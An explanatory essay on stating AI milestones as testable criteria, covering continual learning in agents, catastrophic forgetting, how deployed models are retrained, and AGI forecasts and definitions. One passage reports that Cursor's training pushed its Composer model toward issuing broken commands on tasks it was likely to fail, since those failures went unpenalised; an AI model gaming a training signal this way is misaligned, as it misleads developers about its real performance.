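# Defining and Testing AI Milestones by What Agents Can Learn and Do

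## What an AI agent keeps from experience

An AI milestone is a level of AI capability whose arrival people forecast or announce. A functional criterion is a milestone defined by what a system must demonstrably learn or do, whenever that happens. A dated milestone mainly states when someone expects a capability, and leaves the test vague or secondary. For example, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. A functional criterion for continual learning might require that an agent, once a manager has corrected it, gets the same point right in next month's work without being corrected again.

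Continual learning means using earlier experience to improve over a sequence of tasks without losing useful abilities. On-the-job learning is continual learning from the ordinary work, feedback and mistakes of a particular job. Many researchers regard the lack of on-the-job learning as a large obstacle to general-purpose AI. To test for it, we first need to know which parts of an AI agent can change with experience and how long each change lasts.

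Such an agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the output is useful. After that, they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model's context is what it can read at one time while it works, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any open documents. The context has a limit, but it can be large. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens (pieces of words), or some 25 novels.

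A language model alone can only produce text. A language-model agent is a model inside a harness, the software that runs its actions and manages its context, tools and stored notes. When the model writes a request to open a spreadsheet, the harness opens the file and puts the contents into the context. Many harnesses also keep notes, files and "skills" (reusable written procedures or code) from one task to the next. An agent's persistent state is everything it keeps in this way outside its weights.

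### One correction, three places

Suppose an agent drafts invoices for a firm and lists prices with tax included. The manager replies, "our invoices use net prices", meaning prices before tax.

The manager's typed sentence goes straight into the context. The model rereads it at each later step, so the next draft can be correct even though the model's weights haven't changed. OpenAI's GPT-3 model first demonstrated this kind of learning from text on a broad scale in 2020. The correction is lost when the session ends, so when the agent starts a new session on Monday, it includes the tax in the prices again. The correction is lost earlier if the conversation outgrows the context and the harness drops the older part. "Once the context overflows, information simply disappears," as the blog essay *Continual Learning* puts it.

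The harness may also store the correction, as a line in the notes on this firm or as a changed step in the invoicing procedure, and that copy will still be there after the weekend. It has an effect only if the harness puts it back into the context when it is relevant. The correction can therefore be lost even if nobody deletes the file, because the search may fail to find the note, a later note may contradict it, or the firm may move to a different harness and leave the old files behind. If the firm changes only the model, the notes remain. Transformer describes the memory of Anthropic's assistant Claude as a store of this kind, a separate database of chat information that the model can consult.

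Finally, the developer can turn the correction into training data and adjust the weights. This changes the model's default, so it no longer needs a note. The change also reaches everyone else who uses the updated model, including firms whose invoices should show tax, unless the training ties the rule to this one customer. The change can be lost if later training overwrites it, or if the developer returns to an earlier version or replaces the whole model. Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*, Anysphere has told US lawmakers that it plans to explore phasing such models out. If it switched to another base model, it would have to repeat whatever training it wanted to keep.

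### Continual learning as an update

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test built from professional assignments, puts all of this into one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n counts learning updates, θ is the weights, and s is the persistent state. The experience e is whatever the agent can learn from at that point, including records of its actions, results from its tools, training examples, and feedback. U is the procedure that turns the old weights and state into new ones. In the invoice case, e is the faulty draft and the manager's sentence, and U could simply be a standing rule to write a line in the notes after every correction.

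Most agents run with frozen weights, and the formula then reduces to:

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

The same θₙ goes in and comes out. Only s has changed. Everything that separates Tuesday's agent, which gets the invoice right, from Monday's is in the stored notes, and deleting them brings Monday's agent back. If the correction reached only the context and the harness saved none of it, then s has not changed either, and nothing carries over to the next task. (When the paper goes on to model a run action by action, it counts the current context as part of s too. For learning across tasks, what matters is the part that lasts.)

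The formula covers bad updates as well as good ones. A note that reads "always use net prices", filed where the agent will wrongly apply it to every client, changes s as much as a correct note would. The paper's definition of continual learning therefore adds the aim of improving later performance and preserving useful earlier abilities. *Continual Learning* similarly distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it. For example, an agent that files the manager's sentence but keeps printing prices with tax has stored the sentence without learning to do the invoices.

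The boundary between θ and s is not always obvious. The paper reserves θ for the main model and puts auxiliary state outside it into s. Google's Titans design runs a small memory module next to a frozen core model, and the module adjusts its own weights during use. The module would seem to belong to s under this convention, even though its weights change much as they would in training. Researchers who claim that an agent learned "without changing its weights" should therefore specify which weights they mean.

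### Why new learning can erase old

The main technical obstacle to lasting learning from training on every correction as it arrives is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new material. This has been known since 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen published experiments on a small network learning arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts one of them. The network first learned the 17 sums that involve adding one, then trained on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five learning trials, its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network could not answer any of the first set correctly. People also forget when new material competes with old, but gradually. Barnes and Underwood had shown this with volunteers who learned to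 pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by later learning. It happens because a network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, which also lets it generalise to cases it has not met. Training on 2 + 3 changes weights that 1 + 3 also depends on, and once the old sums are no longer in the training data, nothing corrects the change. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, so some trace must have survived, though French adds that later work found deeper forgetting.

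Forgetting reflects a general tension between stability, which is how well a learner keeps what it knew, and plasticity, which is how readily it takes in what is new. A system needs both, and *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) treats the balance as a dilemma for brains as well as machines. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a model that never updates is perfectly stable but learns nothing. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failure to forgetting, loss of plasticity, in which the changes left by earlier training gradually reduce a network's ability to learn anything further. It also points out that a system can look stable because it replays all its past data or keeps a separate model for each task. Both methods work, but the storage and computation they need grow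 with experience.

Work on deep networks in 2016 and 2017 produced most of the standard remedies for forgetting. These include penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, mixing old examples in with the new, and adding weights for each new task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method related to the last of these, trains a small set of added weights on top of a frozen model.

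It is still unclear how much these remedies help language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Ordinary training of all the weights cut the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, by 89%, and LoRA cut it by 71%. The team's own method cut it by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. The method gives the model a pool of a million memory slots, of which it uses only a few for any piece of text. For each batch of training text, the method updates only slots that the batch uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely, 500 at a time in this experiment. The team chose to teach single facts in sequence because this is hard for the older methods.

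Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) later reported a less favourable result in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They added memory slots to a finished model of half a billion weights and trained it on medical exam questions. The model forgot very little, with scores on both checks of its old abilities staying within about one point, but it gained only 2.5 percentage points on the exam, less than with LoRA or full training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports the same trade-off between keeping old abilities and learning new ones in a three-billion-weight model trained on science questions. The model learned the task faster with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate given answers, but lost more of its existing abilities than with reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts.

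These are small models, and across the wider literature the severity of forgetting varies too much for a single figure to describe. The studies collected in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) include losses of about 2% and about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a comparison in which some models degraded sharply while others barely changed. One of the studies concludes that fine-tuning skews how a model identifies its task but leaves the ability itself in place, which recalls the networks that relearned so quickly. The risk of forgetting is real, but its size depends on the model, the data and the training method, so developers have to measure it in each case. *Transformer*'s claim that forgetting is no less inevitable in today's large models than in the toy networks of 35 years ago is therefore too strong.

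### How deployed models change today

That need to measure is one reason developers usually update deployed models in batches. They train, test the new version for lost abilities, and then release it. Most systems repeat the same mistakes until the company ships an update, as Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) notes. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not normally change its weights. Transformer also gives a security reason for this. If every conversation changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training. Replaying old data to protect earlier abilities also takes more computation as experience accumulates.

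Some products do change their weights from use. The best documented is Cursor's coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), a company post that had appeared by March 2026, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and converts users' reactions, such as whether an edit stays in the code, into reward signals. It then adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions, and deploys the new version if the results hold up. Cursor reports that in a live comparison of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

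Five hours is fast, but this is still batch training. Cursor explains that the signal from users is noisy and shows progress only in large batches. Training on that signal can also teach the model bad habits. At one stage the company discarded every example in which Composer issued a broken command, and training then pushed the model towards issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. For the manager with the invoices, the pooling matters more than the speed, because one firm's correction is a tiny share of the training data. Cursor said it was still exploring ways to fit the model to single organisations. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) covers the new interface and the choice of models but not the training cycle, so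 the five-hour figure is best read as a description of early 2026.

The start-up Trajectory comes closer to the manager's case. It takes an open-source model, connects it to one customer's product and retrains it on feedback from that product. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, relaying a TechCrunch report of November 2026, names Harvey and Rogo as companies already using the platform to train models for legal and financial work. Here too, experience must pass checks before it changes the deployed weights. According to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, a profile of the company, customers choose which data enters training, and each update must pass their tests and get their approval before it reaches production. The platform also uses the same feedback to improve prompts and harnesses, so when an agent stops making a mistake, the customer cannot tell from that alone whether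 θ or s has changed.

Announcements about memory also leave it unclear whether a model's weights change. When Meta released its Muse Wonder model in October 2026, its AI chief Alexandr Wang said that it could carry information across "days, weeks, months" (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). A model could do that by storing notes, without any change to its weights.

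Research has gone further than these products. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Nobody had independently replicated the result when the article appeared. Each session started from the original weights, so the second edit did not build on the first. In the formula's terms, the model went from θ₀ to θ₁ several times but never reached θ₂.

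## Stating a milestone as a date or as a test

Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The deadline is clear and has almost arrived, but nobody can grade the prediction because he did not say what would count as solved. An optimist might call it correct, citing Cursor's five-hour training cycle or assistants that keep notes for months. A sceptic might answer that neither learns a job the way a new employee does. The two could disagree about the prediction even if they agreed on every fact about current products.

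### One name, several dates

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI as capable as a person at most intellectual work, have the same problem on a larger scale. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack something essential.

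Forecasting sites cannot leave the matter there, because they need written rules for settling a question, known as resolution criteria. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asked for the date of the easier milestone. Its criteria appear, under the question's earlier and grander title, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. One system must be able to:

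- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, from a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing a pronoun that only common sense can match to the right noun;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
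- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

The AI must also be a single integrated system, able for instance to explain its exam answers, rather than a bundle of specialised programs. Of the four tests, only the Atari game measures learning from experience. A trader on Manifold, another forecasting site, bet against the milestone in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* and gave the Atari game and the single-system rule as the reasons.

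The harder Metaculus question concerns the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces its criteria as of March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges may send text, images and audio and try hard to show that it is a machine. It must assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware, and average at least 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The fourth criterion is a programming benchmark. None of these criteria requires the system to learn from experience, so in this respect the "general" question is less demanding than the "weakly general" one.

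The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, wrote a work-based definition for its expert panel. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), summarises it as requiring AI to outdo the top 10% of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, uses two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" becomes possible when they can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

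| Milestone | Who forecast it, and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users, October 2026 | 8 November 2030 |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | 2116 |

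The two Metaculus medians are from the same day, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, and are three years and two months apart. Most of that gap presumably comes from the difference between the tests. The 2050 figure is harder to compare because it came from different people about six months earlier and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's median expert gave that an 80% chance.

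The AI Impacts result is the strangest, because its two milestones should have nearly the same date. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers' median date for it was 69 years later. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) puts the effect of the wording at more than seventy years and attributes most disagreement about AGI timelines to differing definitions. The gap is also a reason to distrust both dates, since researchers with a carefully worked-out forecast would not change it by decades because the question asked about occupations instead of tasks.

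### When the requirement moves

Forecasters who share a definition of a milestone can still disagree about how to recognise it in the data. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's forecasters could not measure that directly, so they relied on time horizons, which are published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. Each forecaster chose the horizon that an automated coder would need at 80% success and then estimated when models would reach it.

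In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had also switched to a new version of METR's measurements and added three recent models, and Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. The update does not estimate how much each change contributed to the shift of about a year and a half.

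Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, that saves a little over six months. The true saving is probably smaller, because doublings in the group's model get faster as AI begins to speed up research. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, explained in the comments why his own dates were later. In AI Futures Project's model, he wrote, raising the requirement from one year to his own value of 125 (he gives no unit, but presumably means years) delays the automated coder from October 2028 to December 2029. That is nearly seven doublings in 14 months, or two months each, and at that rate Kokotajlo's cut would save only about three months. If the cut is applied before the faster trend, at the old doubling time of 5.5 months, it could save almost nine. So the lower requirement probably accounts for between a sixth and a half of the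 shift, and the new data and the faster trend for the rest.

Lifland's forecast supports the same conclusion. It moved by about as much, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update mentions no change in his requirement. (His horizon is much longer and takes more doublings to reach, so a faster trend also moves his date further.) But the effects of data and requirement can't be fully separated, because Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast through both. It added a point to the trend, and it also led him to accept a shorter trend as sufficient.

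In the same discussion, one commenter criticized the milestone itself, objecting that no company faces the choice between firing its engineers and giving up AI, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland could not resolve a dispute about whether the milestone had arrived. Another suggested watching for when spending on AI approaches spending on engineers' salaries. Someone replying on the group's behalf conceded the weaknesses but said that the alternatives the group had considered "all seemed worse".

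By August the group had found a better measure, though it kept the milestone. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) admits that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It gives more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, the time left is:

months left = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

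Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. Using the required uplift of 32 from the group's full model adds less than four months. By comparison, the difference between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's horizon requirements changed the date by 14 months. Choosing the requirement is still a judgement, but it now affects the date much less.

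The August update also fixed an ambiguity in the dates. The forecasters had never settled whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if neither government intervention nor anything else slowed AI down. They now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Without that assumption, if a government slowed AI down and a date was missed, readers couldn't tell whether the forecast had been bad.

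### What each form is good for

A date helps anyone who has to plan. A firm deciding whether to train more bookkeepers needs to know whether an AI that learns bookkeeping is likely in two years or in twenty, and a test alone cannot provide that estimate.

Dates also let people check who forecasts well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd found that his own figures for the end of 2026 had been too low. The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* in a similar way, and by August 2026 it judged that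 progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

This kind of scoring only works if forecasters commit to details. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that a vague statement is more likely to come true, but a specific one is more useful even if it turns out to be unlikely. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, contains both specific and vague predictions. Benaich graded his ten predictions from the previous year as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong, and he counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them hold. But his last prediction for the coming year is just "AGI 2027". Lee points out that a definition matters more for this forecast than for any of the others, and it has none. If an AI company announces AGI in 2027, Benaich can claim success and a critic can deny it, and no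 further fact about the system will settle the disagreement.

A functional criterion has the opposite strengths. Anyone can apply it at any time, and it stays the same when a forecast is wrong. When a user opened the Manifold market on weak AGI, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. In October 2025, the Metaculus question was still open and its median had moved to 17 October 2027. By June 2026 the median was 23 June 2028, and by late October it had moved more than nine months earlier, to a date in 2027. Throughout these changes, the question still required a system to explore the same 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

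However, a test only helps if somebody runs it. In the copy of 26 October 2026, Metaculus gives the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI as 23 September 2026 to November 2029. Forecasters therefore put about a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed. They could do this because the question resolves to the day developers first described the winning system, even if the ruling comes later. Many forecasters apparently thought it quite possible that an existing model already qualified but nobody had yet shown it.

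The more serious weakness is that a system can pass a precise test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. A developer could train one model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge, and that single system might meet those criteria without being any more general than before. The limit of ten SAT exams was meant to prevent some of this, but outsiders can hardly check whether a model trained on much of the internet has stayed within it. The harder question has a similar gap. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small market, raises the concern that a rigid model might satisfy the question even if it can't create new capabilities for itself. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though only a handful had traded.

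Tests can also miss something that has happened. *AI 2027* predicted how prominent AI would become to the public, as measured by a particular survey. The survey showed no rise, but the forecasters think AI has plainly become more prominent, and the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raises the possibility that another measure would have been better.

The two forms are easy to combine. In Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, traders estimate the chance that an AI will score above 95% by each of several years, on a scale where GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 58%. Traders know exactly what result they are forecasting, and their forecasts can be scored because each has a deadline.

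### Rewriting Douglas's prediction

Douglas made his remark on the podcast No Priors, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). His employer's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more cautious in August 2025. Transformer quotes him as saying there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", with no date attached. To turn Douglas's version into something that can be graded, an author has to supply a system, a task, a threshold, a judge, a deadline and a probability. One possible result is:

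> Will a trial published by 30 June 2027 show an AI agent learning at least 16 of 20 office jobs from its managers' ordinary feedback? Three independent graders must judge that it has done so, and the agent must be one that any business can buy by 31 December 2026.

The system is the whole agent as customers buy it, including the model, the harness and the persistent state. Naming only a model isn't enough, because the agent is supposed to change. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many existing techniques for evaluation and alignment assume a single static model. The question should therefore fix the version at the start and allow any update the product makes by itself to its notes or weights. The vendor's engineers may not write special instructions or run extra training for the trial.

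The task should include lessons that nobody states. In the invoice example, the manager states a rule, such as using net prices, and the graders check whether the agent follows it a month later. An agent could pass that test by copying each rule into a file and rereading the file before every assignment. That would be useful to the firm, but few people would call it a satisfying solution to continual learning. In each job, the agent should therefore do 60 assignments over three months, with the manager teaching it 20 lessons in the first two months. The manager explains the mistake in half of these lessons and in the rest just sends back an edited draft, as busy people do, so the agent has to work out what was wrong. The third month includes cases where a lesson applies in a new form and cases where applying it would be a mistake. An agent can still use notes, but they have to cover what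 it learned from the edits and when each lesson applies.

A job counts as learned if the agent handles at least 90% of the third-month cases correctly without a reminder. The agent must also keep its earlier abilities, with its score on a fixed set of tasks falling by no more than two percentage points. A fresh copy of the agent, without the two months of experience, must also fail at least half of the third-month cases. Otherwise the trial might only show that the model already knew how to write invoices. The word "satisfying" allows other thresholds too. A stricter author could hire people for the same jobs and require the agent to match them. Whatever threshold the author chooses, they should publish it before the trial starts.

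Who judges a milestone matters as much as the numbers it sets. Metaculus's harder question can resolve on a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers, according to a copy on Manifold, so a company could settle it with an announcement. OpenAI declared in September 2026, based on its own measurements, that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. The market on weak AGI relied on agreement among "industry experts", and a trader there refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. For Douglas's question, three graders should mark the work by majority vote, without knowing whether the experienced agent or the fresh copy produced it. None of them should work for the vendor or for anyone with money on the outcome.

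The product must be on sale by the end of 2026, since that is what Douglas predicted. The trial has until June 2027, because a three-month trial of a product released in December cannot finish before spring. If nobody runs the trial by then, the question should be void, because resolving it as "no" would penalise Douglas for other people's lack of interest.

Douglas did not give a probability. His flat "gets solved" sounds like 80% or 90%, but only he can say. Forecasters need the number to score his prediction. One standard measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Without a probability, a failed prediction looks equally bad whether its author was nearly certain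 or thought the event slightly more likely than not.

A probability of about 15% seems reasonable for the version above at the end of 2026, assuming that someone runs the trial. Cursor pools feedback from all its users, and Trajectory's customers have to approve each update. Meta claims that Muse Wonder's memory lasts for months, but that is not yet evidence that the memory helps an agent do a job better. However, agents are getting better at using notes, and Todd's results are a reason not to assume slow progress. Someone who trusts notes more could defend 30%.

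A published trial would settle the question if it included the starting version, the record of every correction, and blind grades for both the experienced agent and its fresh copy. None of this evidence settles it, and another product launch or a higher score on an ordinary benchmark would not either. A trial of one product in three or four jobs would not be enough for a "yes", but it should change the 15% estimate a lot.

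### Patel's two dates

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who regards the lack of on-the-job learning as the main obstacle to using AI as an employee, stated his forecasts more carefully. As of June 2025, he was willing to bet at even odds on two dates (Patel, 2025). The first was 2028 for an AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. This includes finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and sending the form to the tax authority. The second was 2032 for an AI that can learn "any white collar work" on the job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

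The tax forecast is nearly complete as a test. It has a task, a standard, a year and a probability, and a small firm could try it on its own accounts. It still needs a judge and a rule for errors, such as whether one missed receipt counts as a failure. The forecast about learning leaves more unsettled because its example is narrower than its claim. If an AI video editor succeeds and an AI paralegal does not, the example has come true without establishing the claim about "any white collar work". The editor might even succeed without learning much on the job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcasting tasks. A six-month trial would also have to start by the middle of 2032 to finish that year.

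A forecast of 50% also gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so we will learn little from the outcome at the end of 2032 about how good a forecaster Patel is. He could fix this by adding the years by which he sees a 10% and a 90% chance.

Still, Patel described the ability clearly enough for others to dispute his date. In another reply, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* put the 50% date for the same kind of learning at the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did, arguing that AI will by then be speeding up its own research. Both dates are for the same ability, so the gap reflects different expectations about AI research.

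Douglas's date of 2026 and Patel's date of 2032 may not reflect a disagreement. Patel also expects AI companies to release "a broken early version of continual learning" well before anything that learns like a person. If Douglas would find a good early version satisfying, both dates could be right.

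## Choosing which definition of general intelligence to test

Patel's phrase "any white collar work" implies that learning a job matters as much to general intelligence as doing it. Several other definitions do not mention learning. Anyone writing a test for general intelligence must therefore decide whether a system could pass without learning anything after its training.

An imaginary agent makes the definitions easier to compare. Its weights never change once it is in use, and its harness saves nothing between sessions, so this fixed agent loses every correction overnight. (An agent that keeps notes is not fixed in this sense, even if its weights are frozen.)

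### Work and money

The best-known definition is economic. OpenAI's Charter, which METR dates to 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures performance at paid work, but the Charter doesn't set a pass mark or name a judge. "Most" could refer to occupations, working hours or wages. An AI that took over routine office work, for example, might account for more than half of an economy's working hours but less than half of its wages. "Outperform" could mean doing better work or doing the same work more cheaply.

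This definition does not rule out a fixed agent, but whether one could pass depends on how much of a job's value comes from knowing a particular employer. A fixed agent could translate a manual well, because the manual contains most of what it needs. An account manager who forgot every client overnight would be worth much less, unless somebody provided the full client history each morning.

A financial target gives a clearer pass mark because an accountant can check it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft added a condition to the Charter's wording, requiring the systems to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. However, a fixed agent with enough customers could meet that condition. The clause may also have lapsed, since AgentWiki's *AGI Definition* links to an April 2026 post by the software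 developer Simon Willison whose URL contains the words "now deceased AGI clause".

Investors and journalists use looser definitions. *2026: This is AGI*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and says it has arrived. According to the essay, this ability requires knowledge, reasoning, and the capacity to keep trying until something works. In Sequoia's example, a founder asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches job profiles, conference talks and social media, picks one candidate and drafts an email to her in 31 minutes.

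A fixed agent could do this because everything happens in one session. But if the founder rejected the candidate as too junior, the agent might propose someone equally junior for the next vacancy. Sequoia also suggests asking whether you can "hire" an agent. This is a harder test because most employers expect a new hire to remember the previous week's work. The firm concedes that agents still hallucinate and lose context. It invests in businesses, so it has an interest in founders believing that AGI is here. Sequoia calls its definition functional, but it is not yet a functional criterion because it doesn't specify a task, a threshold or a judge.

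Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, would look at how long people leave an agent running. Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* (2025) describes AGI as "intelligence too valuable to shut off" and compares AI with a child who gradually copes with being apart from its parents for longer. An agent would pass once running it around the clock was worth more than it cost. An advantage of this test is that customers' spending shows whether an agent passes. However, a program that watches a network for break-ins may be worth running day and night even if it isn't general and learns nothing. An agent that failed could also pass later without changing, because the price of computing fell.

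### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to define ability directly. In *Position*, they proposed the Levels of AGI, a scale that rates systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" system matches at least the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile of such adults, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system can reach any of these levels narrowly, as Deep Blue did in chess, or generally, across most non-physical tasks.

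"Competent AGI" is the level closest to what many people mean by AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts it and judges that current models, though superhuman in many respects, are not yet general enough. But the scale does not include a set of tasks, and Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect a very high share but not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

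They object to the Charter's definition because some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear market value, and because measuring economic value seems to require putting the system to work first. They would rather test what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

The scale is stricter than the Charter about learning. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality, since no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. But Morris and colleagues do not say that the system must keep what it learns. A fixed agent that reads the rules of an unfamiliar card game and plays well for an hour has learned a new skill in one sense, so a tester could reasonably pass it.

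The scale also treats every system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of breadth instead. In their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an agent at the fourth degree can operate across most human cognitive task domains.

DeepMind's later work replaces the single rating with a profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Evaluators would give the system and a large sample of adults the same unpublished tasks with the same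 tools. They would then report the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty.

The adults in this sample represent everyone with at least a secondary education, whereas "Levels of AGI" compares a system only with people who have the skill. An AI could answer tax law questions better than most adults but worse than nearly every tax lawyer. Anyone who uses "50th percentile" from either scheme therefore needs to state the comparison group.

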